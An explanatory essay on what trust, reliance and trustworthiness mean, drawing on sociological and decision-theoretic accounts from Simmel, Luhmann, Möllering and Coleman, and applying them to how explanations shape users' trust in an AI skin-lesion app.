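# Trust as an expectation about an unknown future, and what it implies for explaining AI systems to their users

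## What do trust, reliance and trustworthiness mean?

Trust is a positive expectation that someone is willing to depend on, although the outcome is uncertain and could harm them. Sociologists and philosophers developed the idea to describe dealings between people. Researchers in human-computer interaction have studied it since the late 1980s, according to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), and many now ask how far people trust AI systems. Few users can follow how such a system reaches its output, so developers often add an explanation of why it produced that output or how it works in general. Visser, Peters and colleagues observed in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) that a great many studies assume explanations make people trust a system more. Whether they do, and whether anyone should want them to, depends first on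 what "trust" means.

### A spot on the skin

Suppose a woman finds a dark spot on her forearm that she does not remember. She photographs it with her phone, and an app labels it harmless. The app also shows an explanation, perhaps her photograph with part of the spot's edge coloured in. She must decide whether to see a doctor. If the app is right, an appointment would waste an afternoon and maybe some money, but if it is wrong and she stays at home, a melanoma will keep growing. She cannot check the app's answer herself, which is why she used the app.

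*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) mentions consumer apps, available in some countries, that detect common skin cancers. It reports that use of one such app was associated with a rise in health-care claims for skin malignancies. The rise could mean that the app caught more cancers, or that it led to the treatment of some that would never have done harm.

Everyday speech uses "trust" for several things in this story. In the strict sense, trust is her state of mind. She expects the verdict to prove correct and is ready to let her health depend on it. The app's trustworthiness is the set of properties that would justify trusting it, such as how often it correctly classifies spots like hers, on skin like hers, from a phone photo taken in a bathroom. Reliance is the act of depending on the app, whatever her attitude. She relies on it if she skips the doctor because of the verdict.

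Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, point out that people often trust an untrustworthy model, and that not everyone will trust even the most trustworthy one. A polished screen might make the woman trust the classifier more, and a story about a cousin's missed melanoma might make her trust it less, but neither changes the classifier itself.

She may also trust the app without relying on it. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, note that people who trust a system highly may still do a task themselves when the risks look high. So she may believe the verdict and book an appointment anyway, because being wrong about a melanoma would be too dangerous. Practical obstacles can also keep people from relying on a system they trust. In *Trust in automation*, a classic review of research on autopilots, ship navigation and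 factory controls, Lee and See (2004) write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". They mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

Reliance without trust is just as common. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) describes a patient who follows a doctor's treatment only because there is no other option. Schlicker and colleagues add that time pressure and social conformity can make behaviour look trusting when it is not. If the nearest dermatologist has no appointments until spring, the woman may go by the app's verdict while doubting it. An observer who saw her stay at home would learn very little about her trust, because relying on the verdict "harmless" means doing nothing, and people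 do nothing for many reasons.

Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, as when the app misses a melanoma and she stays at home. Under-reliance means rejecting the system when it is right, as when the spot is harmless and she sees a doctor regardless. Automation researchers have long called these problems "misuse" and "disuse". Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For disuse, they describe paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Terms vary between authors. Visser and colleagues, for instance, use "overtrust" for relying when it would be wrong to rely, although trust is an attitude and relying is an act.

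Over-reliance and under-reliance are defined by how a decision turned out, so a user who under-relies on a system has not necessarily decided badly. A woman who sees a doctor about a spot that an app correctly called harmless has under-relied on the app. But she may well have made the better choice given what she knew, because the appointment was cheap and the spot could have been a melanoma.

### Two definitions and what they share

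Two definitions of trust dominate research on the users of AI systems, and neither comes from research on AI. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust between people at work as the willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person who trusts them, and it holds "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude in which a person expects that an agent, human or machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" even though the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

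How common the two definitions are depends on which papers one counts. Vereschak and colleagues surveyed 83 experimental papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions, of which ten used Lee and See's definition and three used that of Mayer and colleagues. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* found that eight of 24 papers in human-computer interaction relied on the definition by Mayer and colleagues, while *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) names Lee and See's as the most common in work on trust in AI. More worryingly, only 22 of the 83 papers in the survey by Vereschak and colleagues defined trust at all. In the other 61, readers have to guess from the questionnaire or the task what the researchers thought they were measuring.

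Both definitions contain an expectation, uncertainty and vulnerability. One can see what each contributes by taking it out of the skin-lesion case.

Trust requires a positive expectation. If the woman who follows the app because she has no doctor lacks one, she relies on the app without trusting it. Being able to predict someone's behaviour is not enough. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Employees know how this boss will react, so nobody volunteers to bring bad news.

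There is no uncertainty if a laboratory has already examined the spot and she knows the result. She may still photograph it out of curiosity, but she no longer has anything to trust the app about.

For Mayer and colleagues, being vulnerable means having something important to lose. They describe an employee who cooperates with a colleague she does not trust, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm to her. She looks trusting, but she perceives hardly any risk. Vereschak and colleagues argue that vulnerability already includes uncertainty, which would make Lee and See's wording slightly redundant. They also found that only three of the 11 definitions in their survey mention vulnerability. In an experiment, a volunteer who judges photographs of a stranger's skin for a fixed fee has little to lose, so what she reports about the app may not be trust.

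The definitions differ on whether trust is an attitude or an intention. Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as the attitude and reliance as the behaviour. In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) interpret Mayer and colleagues as defining trust as an intention. Their example is a driver who claims to trust her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour but keeps to her usual road, so she has the attitude without the intention. The distinction is useful but slightly less clear than this suggests, since Mayer and colleagues themselves once call willingness an attitude, and Vereschak and colleagues class both definitions as attitudes. It does little harm to include both the expectation and the readiness to depend on it in trust,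 as long as the act of relying is kept separate.

According to Mayer and colleagues, a person decides whether to act on her trust by comparing it with the risk she perceives in the situation, apart from her relationship with the party she might trust. She takes the risk if her trust is greater. The same level of trust in the app may therefore be enough for her to rely on it about a pale spot she has had for years, but not about a new one that bleeds.

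A second difference concerns who or what can be trusted. Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition to parties that the trusting person perceives as acting with volition. They write that a farmer who plants a field takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Lee and See drop the restriction. *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) suggests using Mayer and colleagues' definition where an output can affect someone's health or finances, and Lee and See's where the person has less at stake. This is odd advice for the skin app, because it selects the definition that requires the trusted party to be seen as having a will, and whether an app has one, or needs one to be trusted, is much disputed.

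### Where an explanation comes in

Mayer and colleagues trace trust partly to the truster's general inclination to trust and partly to three perceived qualities of the other party: ability, benevolence towards the truster, and integrity, meaning adherence to principles the truster accepts. Lee and See adapt these qualities to machines as performance, process and purpose. Schlicker and colleagues summarise these as how well the system achieves the user's goals, whether its algorithms suit the situation, and whether the user sees it as being on her side. Ability is specific to a task, so an app that classifies moles well may be useless for a rash.

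In these models, trust depends on how trustworthy the system appears to be. Schlicker and colleagues therefore separate actual from perceived trustworthiness. People infer actual trustworthiness from cues, and the inference can fail because the cues are irrelevant or missing, or because people overlook or misread them. An explanation is one such cue. Adding it to the screen can raise or lower the woman's trust, but the app's accuracy stays the same because the classifier has not changed.

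She might meet any of these kinds of explanation:

- Highlighted input features: the app marks the parts of her photograph that counted most towards the verdict.
- Similar examples: it displays pictures of other people's spots that look like hers and have a known diagnosis.
- A confidence score, which is the probability that the system reports for its own answer.
- A general description of the system's limits, for instance that it performs worse on blurred photographs or on skin tones that were rare among its training images.
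- Reasons written by a language model, in ordinary sentences about the even colour and regular edge of the spot.

The description of limits is the same for every user and every photograph. The others concern this one verdict.

Each kind requires something different of her. A coloured edge helps only if she knows what a worrying edge looks like. *SketchXplain* (2026) proposes simple drawings, based on the ABCDE criteria for melanoma (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution), to help non-specialists spot suspicious lesions. It leaves out a timed user test because lay participants would have needed substantial training in the criteria. Example images need no such training, but *Towards Better Health Conversations* reports that laypeople who used image-based tools for skin conditions tended to anchor on the pictures the app showed them. Written reasons are the easiest to read, and perhaps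 therefore the easiest to accept without checking. Peters and Visser warned in 2023 that language models write convincing and coherent text but also make up facts, including entire quotations and references. A fluent paragraph about a regular edge may not describe anything the classifier computed.

An explanation can also give a user reason to doubt the verdict. If the coloured region lies on a shadow next to the spot, the woman has learned something she could not have learned from the word "harmless" alone. Visser and colleagues trace this double use to LIME, an early and popular method for explaining single predictions. Its developers presented explanations as a help in deciding when to trust a prediction and when not to, and showed a case where the explanation exposed a wrong causal relation behind the output. But when they described the benefits in general, they wrote about getting people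 to trust machine learning.

Explanations could aim to raise users' trust, to calibrate it so that it matches how well the system performs, or to lower it, perhaps as far as distrust, which is an active expectation of failure or harm. These goals are different, and a designer deciding what to show under the system's verdict cannot always serve all of them.

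## Why is trust tied to an unknown future?

The woman with the skin app no longer needs to trust it about the spot on her forearm once a laboratory has examined the spot. Georg Simmel, a German sociologist who wrote about trust in the first decade of the twentieth century, generalized this point. He called trust a hypothesis about how another person will behave, certain enough to act on but "intermediate between knowledge and ignorance about a man". Möllering (2006), in *The Leap of Faith*, explains that we must know something about a person to trust him, but have no need to trust him if we know everything about him.

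Most dealings fall between these limits, and Simmel thought that more of them do so in modern life. According to Frederiksen's encyclopedia entry *Trust* (2017), Simmel observed that people used to know a great deal about a few others and now know a little about many. A bus passenger, for example, knows only that the driver works for the bus company. That is usually enough, because institutions keep people's behaviour fairly predictable.

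Simmel's hypothesis concerns future behaviour, but the unknown fact may be about the present or the past. The woman's spot is already a melanoma or not when she photographs it, and a juror may trust a witness about an accident that happened last year. In these cases the future matters because the person has to act before she knows, and any harm will come later.

Simmel thought that trust in a person involves more than a hypothesis. He mentions a farmer who believes his crops will grow and a trader who believes people will want his goods. Both extend past experience into the future, which Simmel called a weak form of inductive knowledge. Trust in a person contains a "further element", which he found hard to describe and compared to religious faith. It is the feeling that our idea of a person and the person herself belong together, so that we give ourselves over to the idea without resistance.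 He wrote that this feeling "may rest upon particular reasons, but is not explained by them".

Simmel's readers disagree about whether the farmer's belief counts as trust. Möllering thinks Simmel did not count it as proper trust, while Frederiksen lists it as one of three foundations of trust in Simmel's work, next to faith and the reasoned hypothesis. If Frederiksen is right, expecting the world to go on as before is already a basic kind of trust. Mayer and colleagues are closer to Möllering's reading, because their farmer takes a risk on the weather without trusting it.

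### More futures than anyone can check

Niklas Luhmann, another German sociologist, asked what trust does for the people who have it. *Trust and Power* (Luhmann, 2017), the current English edition of his 1968 German book on trust, starts from the observation that the future holds far more possibilities than can become real. Suppose two parents want to go out and leave their child with a babysitter. Even if the evening depended on only ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the child wakes up or the babysitter falls asleep, it could go in 1,024 different ways.

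Luhmann calls this surplus of possibilities complexity. Animals face it too, but he thinks only humans are aware of it and know they have to choose. Other people add to it, since each has their own point of view and may do something nobody foresaw. Luhmann writes that a person who tried to take all this in at once could not even get up in the morning. They could not take precautions either, because guarding against one thing means taking many others for granted.

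People therefore need some way to reduce the number of futures they have to consider. Prediction helps, but Lewis and Weigert (1985), in *Trust as a Social Reality*, argue that it is not enough, because people would lack the time to work everything out even if every event had a fixed cause. They can instead treat most possible futures as if these had no chance of happening. The parents who trust the babysitter leave the house as though the evening could go only a few ways.

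Trust does this in the present. Luhmann distinguishes the future as it looks now from the future that will one day be the present, and he describes trust as pruning only the first. The child is still as likely to fall down the stairs, but that danger no longer keeps the parents at home.

When people trust, they infer more from their information than it can support. *Inviting or Avoiding Deception through Trust?* (Möllering, 2008) uses Luhmann's term for this, "overdrawn information". For example, a neighbour says that the babysitter was lovely with her twins, and the parents infer from this one remark how the babysitter would behave in a fire.

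In *The Dilemma of Trust in the Risk Society*, a recent commentary based on Luhmann's theory, Esposito (2024) explains that people who trust monitor their trust without checking each individual fact. Parents who trust a babysitter do not ring every ten minutes to ask whether the stove is off, but they may withdraw their trust if the babysitter arrives an hour late or the child says something odd at breakfast. Esposito calls this attitude "controlled indifference". It lets people do much more than they could if they relied only on what they had checked themselves. Frederiksen adds that, for Luhmann, people who lack a shared background build trust in small steps, each with a limited risk. The parents might start by leaving the child with the babysitter for an hour in the afternoon.

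Luhmann explains why trust is useful, but trust can be useful without being justified. Parents who trust a negligent babysitter feel as relieved as parents who trust a careful one, at least until something goes wrong. In Luhmann's theory, distrust, like trust, narrows the range of futures people have to consider, but it requires more checking.

### Familiarity, confidence, trust and hope

In the 1968 book, Luhmann used "trust" broadly, for anything that lets people get out of bed in the morning. *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (Luhmann, 2000; first printed in 1988) narrows the term by separating the three attitudes in its title, which people easily confuse.

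Familiarity is knowing what things are and how they usually work. Everyone inevitably divides the world into the familiar and the strange. The parents know what a babysitter is and how an evening with one normally goes before they ask whether to trust this particular babysitter. Trust requires this familiarity, but someone can be completely familiar with a thing and still not trust it.

Confidence, in Luhmann's sense, is an expectation that people hold without considering any alternative. It is unrelated to an AI system's confidence score. His example is a person who leaves the house every morning without a weapon. She could be attacked, but she does not think of arming herself. Similarly, someone on a Sunday walk does not wonder whether a car will leave the road and hit him.

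Trust depends on people seeing a choice. A buyer can turn down a used car, and parents can stay at home instead of hiring a babysitter. When things go wrong, the person on the walk blames the driver, but the buyer of a bad car also blames himself for buying it.

The same expectation can therefore shift between confidence and trust. People accept money without deciding to, which takes confidence, but they need trust to save or invest it. Seeing a doctor takes trust if the patient regards it as her own risky choice, and confidence if she regards it as the only thing to do when ill. If a clinic ran every photograph of a mole through a classifier and offered no alternative, its patients could at most have confidence in the classifier. They could trust the classifier if they were able to ask for a dermatologist instead. Luhmann thinks that people who lack trust hold back, for instance by not investing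 or by seeing a doctor late, while people who lack confidence in a system they cannot leave feel alienated from it.

This rests on his distinction between danger and risk. Both mean possible harm, but people face a risk only if they would attribute the harm to their own decisions. The distinction does not depend on probability. In one of Esposito's examples, a flood is a danger to a town that can do nothing about it. If the town could have reinforced the riverbanks, the same flood is a risk, because the townspeople may later regret having saved the money.

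Luhmann writes at one point that people who refrain from action run no risk, but near the end of the essay he counts the consequences of omissions as risks. The later statement is better. Esposito notes that refusing a risk usually means taking another one, as when someone avoids a vaccine's side effects but risks catching the disease. The woman who stays at home because an app classified her spot as harmless is also taking a risk.

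Hope also differs from trust, although in both people wish for a good outcome without knowing what will happen. In Esposito's summary of Luhmann's earlier book, hope is directed vaguely at the world and disregards the possibility of a bad outcome, while trust involves a decision to depend on particular people and takes that possibility into account. For example, the parents may hope that it will not snow before they drive home, and trust the babysitter to stay with the child if it does.

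Luhmann's final condition is more doubtful. He writes that trust is possible only where the potential damage may be greater than the advantage sought, since otherwise people could simply calculate that the risk is acceptable. The babysitter example meets this condition because an evening at the cinema is worth much less than the child's safety. So does the skin app, which saves its user an afternoon but may put their life at risk. But a dying patient who accepts an experimental treatment stands to gain years and lose a few weeks, and she surely still trusts her doctor. It is also unclear why people should be able to calculate only when the stakes are low. Luhmann adds that a bad outcome must make people regret their action, and this weaker requirement is enough to separate trust from a trivial choice.

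### Why good reasons are not enough

Möllering, a German researcher on trust, took up Simmel's element of faith and gave it a place in a sequence. Möllering (2001), in *The Nature of Trust*, describes trust as a mental process with three parts:

- Interpretation: a person makes sense of what she has experienced and finds good reasons to trust someone.
- Suspension: she sets aside what she cannot know and treats her interpretation as certain for the moment.
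- Expectation: she arrives at a positive view of what the other person will do.

Möllering puts suspension in the middle because he thinks that interpretation alone never leads to trust. *The Leap of Faith* illustrates this with temporary work groups such as film crews, which the organisational researchers Meyerson, Weick and Kramer described in 1996. A camera operator may have to hang from a crane that a stranger has rigged. The members of such a group may never have met and may never meet again, yet they behave almost from the first day as if they trusted each other.

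The operator may reason that the rigger's reputation depends on the film, but the rigger could still be tired or tempted to save ten minutes. The operator may also rely on routine, since everyone on a set knows what a rigger does, though this particular rigger may not be competent or willing to do it. Or trust may grow as the two work together, starting with small favours and later extending to the crane. One of them still has to trust the other first, however, and in many temporary groups trust never develops.

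Each of these bases leaves some doubt. If one of them removed all doubt, the operator would know that the crane was safe and would no longer have to trust anyone. So whenever trust is needed, good reasons still leave some doubt, and Möllering concludes that something else must lead people from those reasons to the expectation.

This conclusion does not quite follow. A gambler also has incomplete reasons, and he places his bet without suspending any doubt. Möllering answers that such a person takes a risk but does not trust. In the 2008 paper he writes that people who still worry about deception have not reached suspension, even if they decide to cooperate. His claim that good reasons never suffice therefore depends partly on how he defines trust. Suppose a woman thinks the app is probably right and stays at home, but lies awake worrying about it. She trusts the app to some degree under Lee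 and See's definition, but not yet under Möllering's. Still, he has identified a real difference between her and a woman who goes to sleep, and a difference in evidence may not explain it.

When people suspend doubt, it remains and can return if things go badly, which Möllering calls a lapse of faith. He borrows the idea of suspension from the philosopher Hegel, whose German term *Aufheben* means both to cancel and to preserve. Möllering gives the example of people who get to know each other online. They will never go on the date they wanted if they worry about every message that might be false, but going on the date does not make the messages true. People also cannot suspend doubt at will. Möllering refers to William James, the American pragmatist, who defended belief without conclusive evidence only where the belief strikes a person as a real possibility.

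It is hard to say how often people do all this. Möllering described his 2008 propositions, including the leap of faith, as preliminary and far from being empirically validated.

### Does trust look ahead at all?

The Danish sociologists Morten Frederiksen and Marie Bruvik Heinskou think that most theories of trust misunderstand how trust relates to time. *Trusting the other or taking a chance?* (2016) starts from a dilemma much like Möllering's. If norms, experience or calculation remove uncertainty, trust rests on certainty and we don't need the word "trust". If uncertainty remains, the theories turn trust into a gamble. But people who trust do not feel that they are gambling, and they often trust others with what matters most to them.

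Luhmann distinguished two ways of experiencing time. In continuity, people expect the future to look like the past, as they do with gravity or bank transfers. In the mode of events, they look ahead to things that may or may not happen, such as an illness or a promotion. Luhmann tied confidence to continuity and trust to events. Frederiksen and Heinskou add a third mode, process, and tie trust to it instead.

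| | Continuity | Process | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where people meet it | Nature, systems, institutions | Interaction with others | Their own decisions and actions |
| How uncertainty appears | Danger | Angst | Risk |
| How certainty appears | Confidence | Trust | Chance |

Process is the experience of being in the middle of something with another person. The idea comes from the philosophers George Herbert Mead, who held that people can observe only the present and must remember or anticipate everything else, and Gilles Deleuze, who wrote about "becoming". Two old friends who cook together follow a familiar rhythm rather than forecast each other's movements. On this view, trust is surrender to such a rhythm, and people become anxious when it breaks. Frederiksen and Heinskou write that the future is "irrelevant to trust". This view competes with the definition of trust as a positive expectation.

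Frederiksen and Heinskou's best example is the publisher Heiner Lindner, whose diary Möllering had analysed earlier. Lindner negotiated with Oskar Lafontaine, who had resigned as German finance minister, over a book about the government he had left. The two men knew each other privately, and Lindner went to Lafontaine's birthday party. Lafontaine told Lindner about rival offers, said he did not want to harm him, and promised him the contract. He then signed a more lucrative one with another publisher. Frederiksen and Heinskou point out that Lindner had avoided working out what would be in Lafontaine's interest. He took for granted that his friend would remain his friend, and began to treat the past as evidence only after the betrayal.

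Frederiksen (2014), in *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, interviewed 19 people in Denmark, aged 23 to 72, and concluded that someone who asks whether she will regret her trust has already stopped trusting. One of them, Yvonne, had run out of petrol and accepted a lift from a stranger. Once in the car, she began to think about what might happen and asked him to pull over. Her trust was gone as soon as she considered the outcomes, though nothing about the man had changed. Another, Jack, assessed his daughter and his sister as drivers and would lend neither of them his car, but he would lend it to his son without offering any assessment.

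If so, Luhmann was wrong to require that people who trust take possible regret into account. But 19 interviews are a narrow basis for that conclusion. Frederiksen chose a method that did not make people justify their trust, because people who must give reasons will invent them. The method also makes it harder to see whether they weighed possible regret. He studied only trust between people and warned against assuming that trust in systems feels the same. Some of his cases may not involve the relevant kind of trust. A man named Leon lent 60,000 euros to his brother, who did not have to repay it until he was back on his feet. Frederiksen reads this as turning a loan into a gift to preserve trust. But to the extent that Leon no longer counts on the money, he does not trust his brother to repay it.

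Luhmann could reply that he already treated trust as something people do in the present about the future they have in view, and that he allowed it can be routine. He could also say that Frederiksen and Heinskou have described something close to confidence. Jack does not consider refusing his son the car, and for Luhmann an expectation without an alternative is confidence, even when it concerns a person. Frederiksen and Heinskou reserve that word for nature, systems and institutions. The dispute is therefore partly about how to define trust and confidence.

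Möllering's account is easier to defend because he denies that trust is a calculated bet. For him, suspension is the point at which people stop weighing outcomes. Yvonne's story fits this account well, since her trust lapsed when a doubt she had set aside came back. Frederiksen thinks his own interviews contradict Möllering, because people who trust experience uncertainty as unthreatening rather than overcoming it. Yet in the same passage he calls trust "a positive expectation of the future", so the two views differ little.

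The weakest part of the objection is the claim that trust is not about the future. Frederiksen and Heinskou themselves write that trust anticipates an unthreatening continuation of the present, which is still something in the future. Frederiksen later distinguished anticipating what is about to come from expecting specific future events. The distinction is useful, but both are ways of looking forward. Lindner's reaction is also hard to understand without an expectation. He felt betrayed because he had counted on Lafontaine, whether or not he had calculated anything.

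The objection does show that people can trust without picturing an outcome and comparing damage with advantage, though some people do make that comparison. Uncertainty and possible harm are part of their situation whether or not they think about them. The first time the woman uses the skin app, she may well think about what would happen if it were wrong. By the tenth spot, she may just glance at the word "harmless" and put the phone away. She still expects the verdict to be right, and she is just as exposed to a missed melanoma.

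## Can trust be expressed as a probability?

By the time she checks her tenth spot, the woman with the skin app expects its verdict to be right without giving it much thought. We can still ask how strongly she expects this, and a natural answer would be a probability between 0 and 1. Some social scientists think trust is simply that probability.

In 1988, the Italian sociologist Diego Gambetta published the best-known definition of trust as a probability. *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents* (Cohen, 2014) quotes him as defining trust as "a particular level of subjective probability" with which someone assesses that another person will perform a particular action. The probability is subjective because it measures how strongly a person believes something, regardless of the true frequency. Gambetta adds that when we say we trust someone, we mean that this probability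 is high enough for us to consider cooperating with them.

How high is high enough? The American sociologist James Coleman gave an answer in 1990.

### Coleman's bet

Coleman's example is a Norwegian shipowner who needed £200,000 to pay for a ship's repair in Amsterdam. He telephoned Hambros, a merchant bank in London, and the manager of its Norwegian department lent him the money without a contract. Coleman says the manager trusted the shipowner, and then analyses the loan as a bet.

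Let p be the chance that the shipowner repays, G what the bank gains if he does, and L what it loses if he does not, both compared with making no loan. The average gain from lending is pG and the average loss is (1 − p)L. The bank should therefore lend if pG is larger than (1 − p)L, which is the same as

p/(1 − p) > L/G.

On the left are the odds that the shipowner performs. Solving for p gives a form that is easier to use:

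p > L/(L + G).

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, the threshold is 9/10. Someone who puts the chance of the gain at 0.95 can expect an average gain of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. At 0.85, they can expect an average loss of 0.5. If Hambros stood to earn £10,000 from the loan and later business with the shipowner, the threshold would be 200,000/210,000, or about 0.95. Lenders have to be nearly sure of their borrowers because they risk a large sum to earn a small one.

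If the loss is larger than the gain, L + G is less than 2L, so the threshold is above one half, and depending on someone is worthwhile only if he is more likely than not to perform. This helps justify Luhmann's condition, which he took from the psychologist Morton Deutsch, that the possible damage must exceed the advantage. Without that condition, Coleman's inequality also covers bets that will probably fail. An investor who could lose £1 or gain £9 needs a probability of success of only 0.1. She may sensibly put money into a start-up that she expects to fail, even though she does not trust its founders to succeed.

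Deutsch's condition, however, excludes too much. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, call it arbitrary and note that Coleman himself objected to it because it would rule out several natural examples of trust. In their view, trust comes in degrees, and even a decision with small risks requires some of it. It seems simpler to drop the condition on the stakes and require instead that the person expects success. The dying patient who accepts an experimental treatment may give it a one-in-five chance of working. She does not trust it to work, though she may be almost certain that her doctor has told her the truth about it.

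Coleman's inequality is therefore a rule about when to rely on someone. It compares the probability p, which belongs to the attitude, with a threshold that depends on what is at stake. In the woman's case, p is the chance that the spot is harmless, given that the app has called it harmless. If she thinks that a missed melanoma would be a thousand times as bad as a wasted afternoon, she should stay at home only if p is above 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. If the app's "harmless" verdicts were right 95 times in 100, p would be 0.95, which is far too low.

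Some people would see a doctor however small the chance that they were seriously ill. Castelfranchi and Falcone account for them by adding to their own model a limit on the damage a person will accept. A person with such a limit rejects any option whose worst outcome exceeds it, however unlikely that outcome is and however much she might gain.

### Where the number comes from

Coleman's inequality does not explain what makes p high or low. Russell Hardin, an American political theorist, proposed that p depends on the trusted person's interests. In Frederiksen and Heinskou's summary, Hardin thinks people trust someone when they expect her interests to include their own, so that she will take them into account whatever she does. Her interests may include theirs because of a friendship, a shared advantage or a power relation, and people learn from experience whether such a reason exists. A babysitter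 who wants to come back next Friday has a reason to look after the child, and a shipowner who will need another loan has a reason to repay this one.

Hardin's view also explains how trust can extend to situations nobody foresaw. Parents cannot predict what the babysitter will do if a pipe bursts. But if she wants to please them, she will probably do something sensible.

A skin app has no interests of its own, but the company behind it does, and it may want satisfied customers and no lawsuits. Those interests only partly include the woman's. If the app misses a melanoma that is found two years later, she may not remember the app's result, and the company would lose nothing. Even a company that cared deeply about her could sell a poor classifier.

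That leaves the app's ability, and Castelfranchi and Falcone's model shows how a probability can leave out the rest. They calculate a degree of trust by multiplying how strongly a person believes four things about someone: that he has the opportunity to do the task, that he is able to do it, that he intends to, and that he will stick to his intention. If parents are 95% sure of each for a babysitter, the product is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, which would fall short of a threshold of 0.9. The multiplication assumes that the four beliefs are independent, which is doubtful, since a babysitter who is keen to do well may also have learned more about children.

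Castelfranchi and Falcone connect the last two beliefs with trustees that have minds, so trusting the app doesn't require them. The woman only has to judge whether the classifier can recognise a spot like hers and whether her photograph is good enough for it to do so. Her trust can still be expressed as a probability, but Hardin's reason for extending that probability to new situations does not apply, because a classifier has no motive to be careful with a kind of spot that is new to it. Her expectations in such cases have to rest on other evidence, such as tests or the classifier's past record.

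Some writers in the same tradition would exclude the app. Castelfranchi and Falcone quote a definition under which a woman trusts a man only if her trust gives him a selfish reason to let her down. They reject it because being trusted can just as well give people a reason to do what they are trusted to do. When two people carry a sofa downstairs, each depends on the other to keep hold of it, and neither would gain by letting go.

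### Does the word "trust" add anything?

The American economist Oliver Williamson thought that social scientists who defined trust in this way no longer needed the word. In *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (Williamson, 1993), he accepted that the loan to the shipowner was a good bet, because Hambros knew him best and had the best prospect of doing more business with him. But he argued that if these reasons explain the loan, trust adds nothing to the explanation. Using the word for such dealings is "redundant at best and can be misleading", because it suggests that the banker did something other than calculate. Williamson reserved trust for family, friends and lovers, who do not monitor each other, judge each other leniently and treat the relationship as all or nothing.

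Cohen, who defends this part of Williamson's argument, thinks it applies well beyond Gambetta and Coleman. Mayer and colleagues wrote that their definition parallels Gambetta's, with vulnerability added. Cohen concludes that if Gambetta's trust is only a calculated risk, so is theirs. Many studies of AI users adopt that definition, so the word "trust" would be unnecessary in those studies too. Cohen adds that it makes no difference how the expectation arose. Even a banker who had no financial information and relied on intuition would have calculative trust under these definitions.

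This stretches the idea of calculation too far. By Williamson's own account, people calculate when they know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, take precautions that are worth their cost, go ahead only if they expect a net gain, and choose the partner who offers the most. A banker who follows his gut need not do any of this. His expectation may be strong or weak, but he has not calculated it.

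Cohen's solution is to define trust as relying on someone's commitment. A firm that does without a contract because its supplier stands to earn a lot from the deal is making a bet. If it does so because the supplier has given its word, it is trusting the supplier, although the two deals look the same from outside. The firm may even have calculated that trusting would be cheaper than hiring lawyers. *Calculative trust* (Reich-Graefe, 2014) takes the opposite view, that trust is inescapably calculative. Cohen is right that a broken promise differs from a lost bet, but an app makes no promises, and its users still have higher or lower expectations of it.

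Castelfranchi and Falcone have a better reply, which is that the probability rests on beliefs about the person being trusted. They agree that the word "trust" would be useless if it meant only a number. They imagine an anxious father whose daughter is going out with a boy from her brother's school. The father asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing, not for the probability that the boy will harm her, and he does not care what colour the boy's car is. His beliefs about what makes someone safe can explain why some of these facts matter to him and others do not, which a probability alone cannot.

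These beliefs also affect what people do. Suppose parents are 95% sure that a babysitter can look after a baby but only 60% sure that she will bother. For another babysitter, the figures are reversed. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.57 for both, but the parents might offer the first babysitter more money and pay for the second to take a first-aid course. They may also rely on one and not the other. Castelfranchi and Falcone expect some people to be more put off by doubts about a person than by doubts about the circumstances, even if the overall chance of success is the same.

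Williamson could answer that economists can discuss all these beliefs without calling them trust. He may be right, but then the dispute is only about vocabulary. People would still hold these expectations, with better or worse grounds, and would still be right or wrong about how often things turn out well.

### Certainty or gambling

Frederiksen and Heinskou begin with a more direct objection to expressing trust as a probability, the dilemma that trust becomes either certainty or gambling. In Gambetta's terms, if p is 1, there is nothing left to trust anyone about, and if p is less than 1, trust is a bet with good odds.

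Only the second half of the dilemma is a problem for defenders of a graded view, because they never claimed that people who trust are certain. Castelfranchi and Falcone restrict their degree of trust to values between 0 and 1 and write that "Trust is never certainty".

Most gamblers do not expect to win. A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, and a bet on a single number pays 35 times the stake. The chance of winning is 1/37, which is below Coleman's threshold of 1/36 for a gain of 35 and a loss of 1, so the player should refuse. If she bets anyway, she hopes to win but does not expect to, whereas the parents expect to find their child safe. Some gamblers do have good odds, such as a blackjack player who counts cards. But he has worked out which cards are left, while the parents have formed a view of the babysitter. Castelfranchi and Falcone make this distinction when they say that risk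 concerns an outcome and trust concerns somebody.

This shows that trust differs from most gambling, though perhaps not from every bet. Frederiksen and Heinskou's stronger point is that people who trust do not feel that they are betting. Frederiksen's interviews support this. Carl, for instance, did not want to lend money to friends. He had borrowed from friends himself and had not been good at paying them back. He kept money out of his friendships altogether rather than working out which friends would repay him. Frederiksen calls this "risk compartmentalisation", in which people confine their worries about outcomes to certain topics, relationships or objects so that they can trust freely elsewhere.

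Carl does not behave as though trust were a continuous calculation. But a probability can describe the strength of an expectation without describing how someone formed it or what it feels like. Gambetta's definition also fits Carl's habit quite well, because it concerns a particular action. A man may be almost certain that a friend will help him move house but rather doubtful that the same friend would repay a loan.

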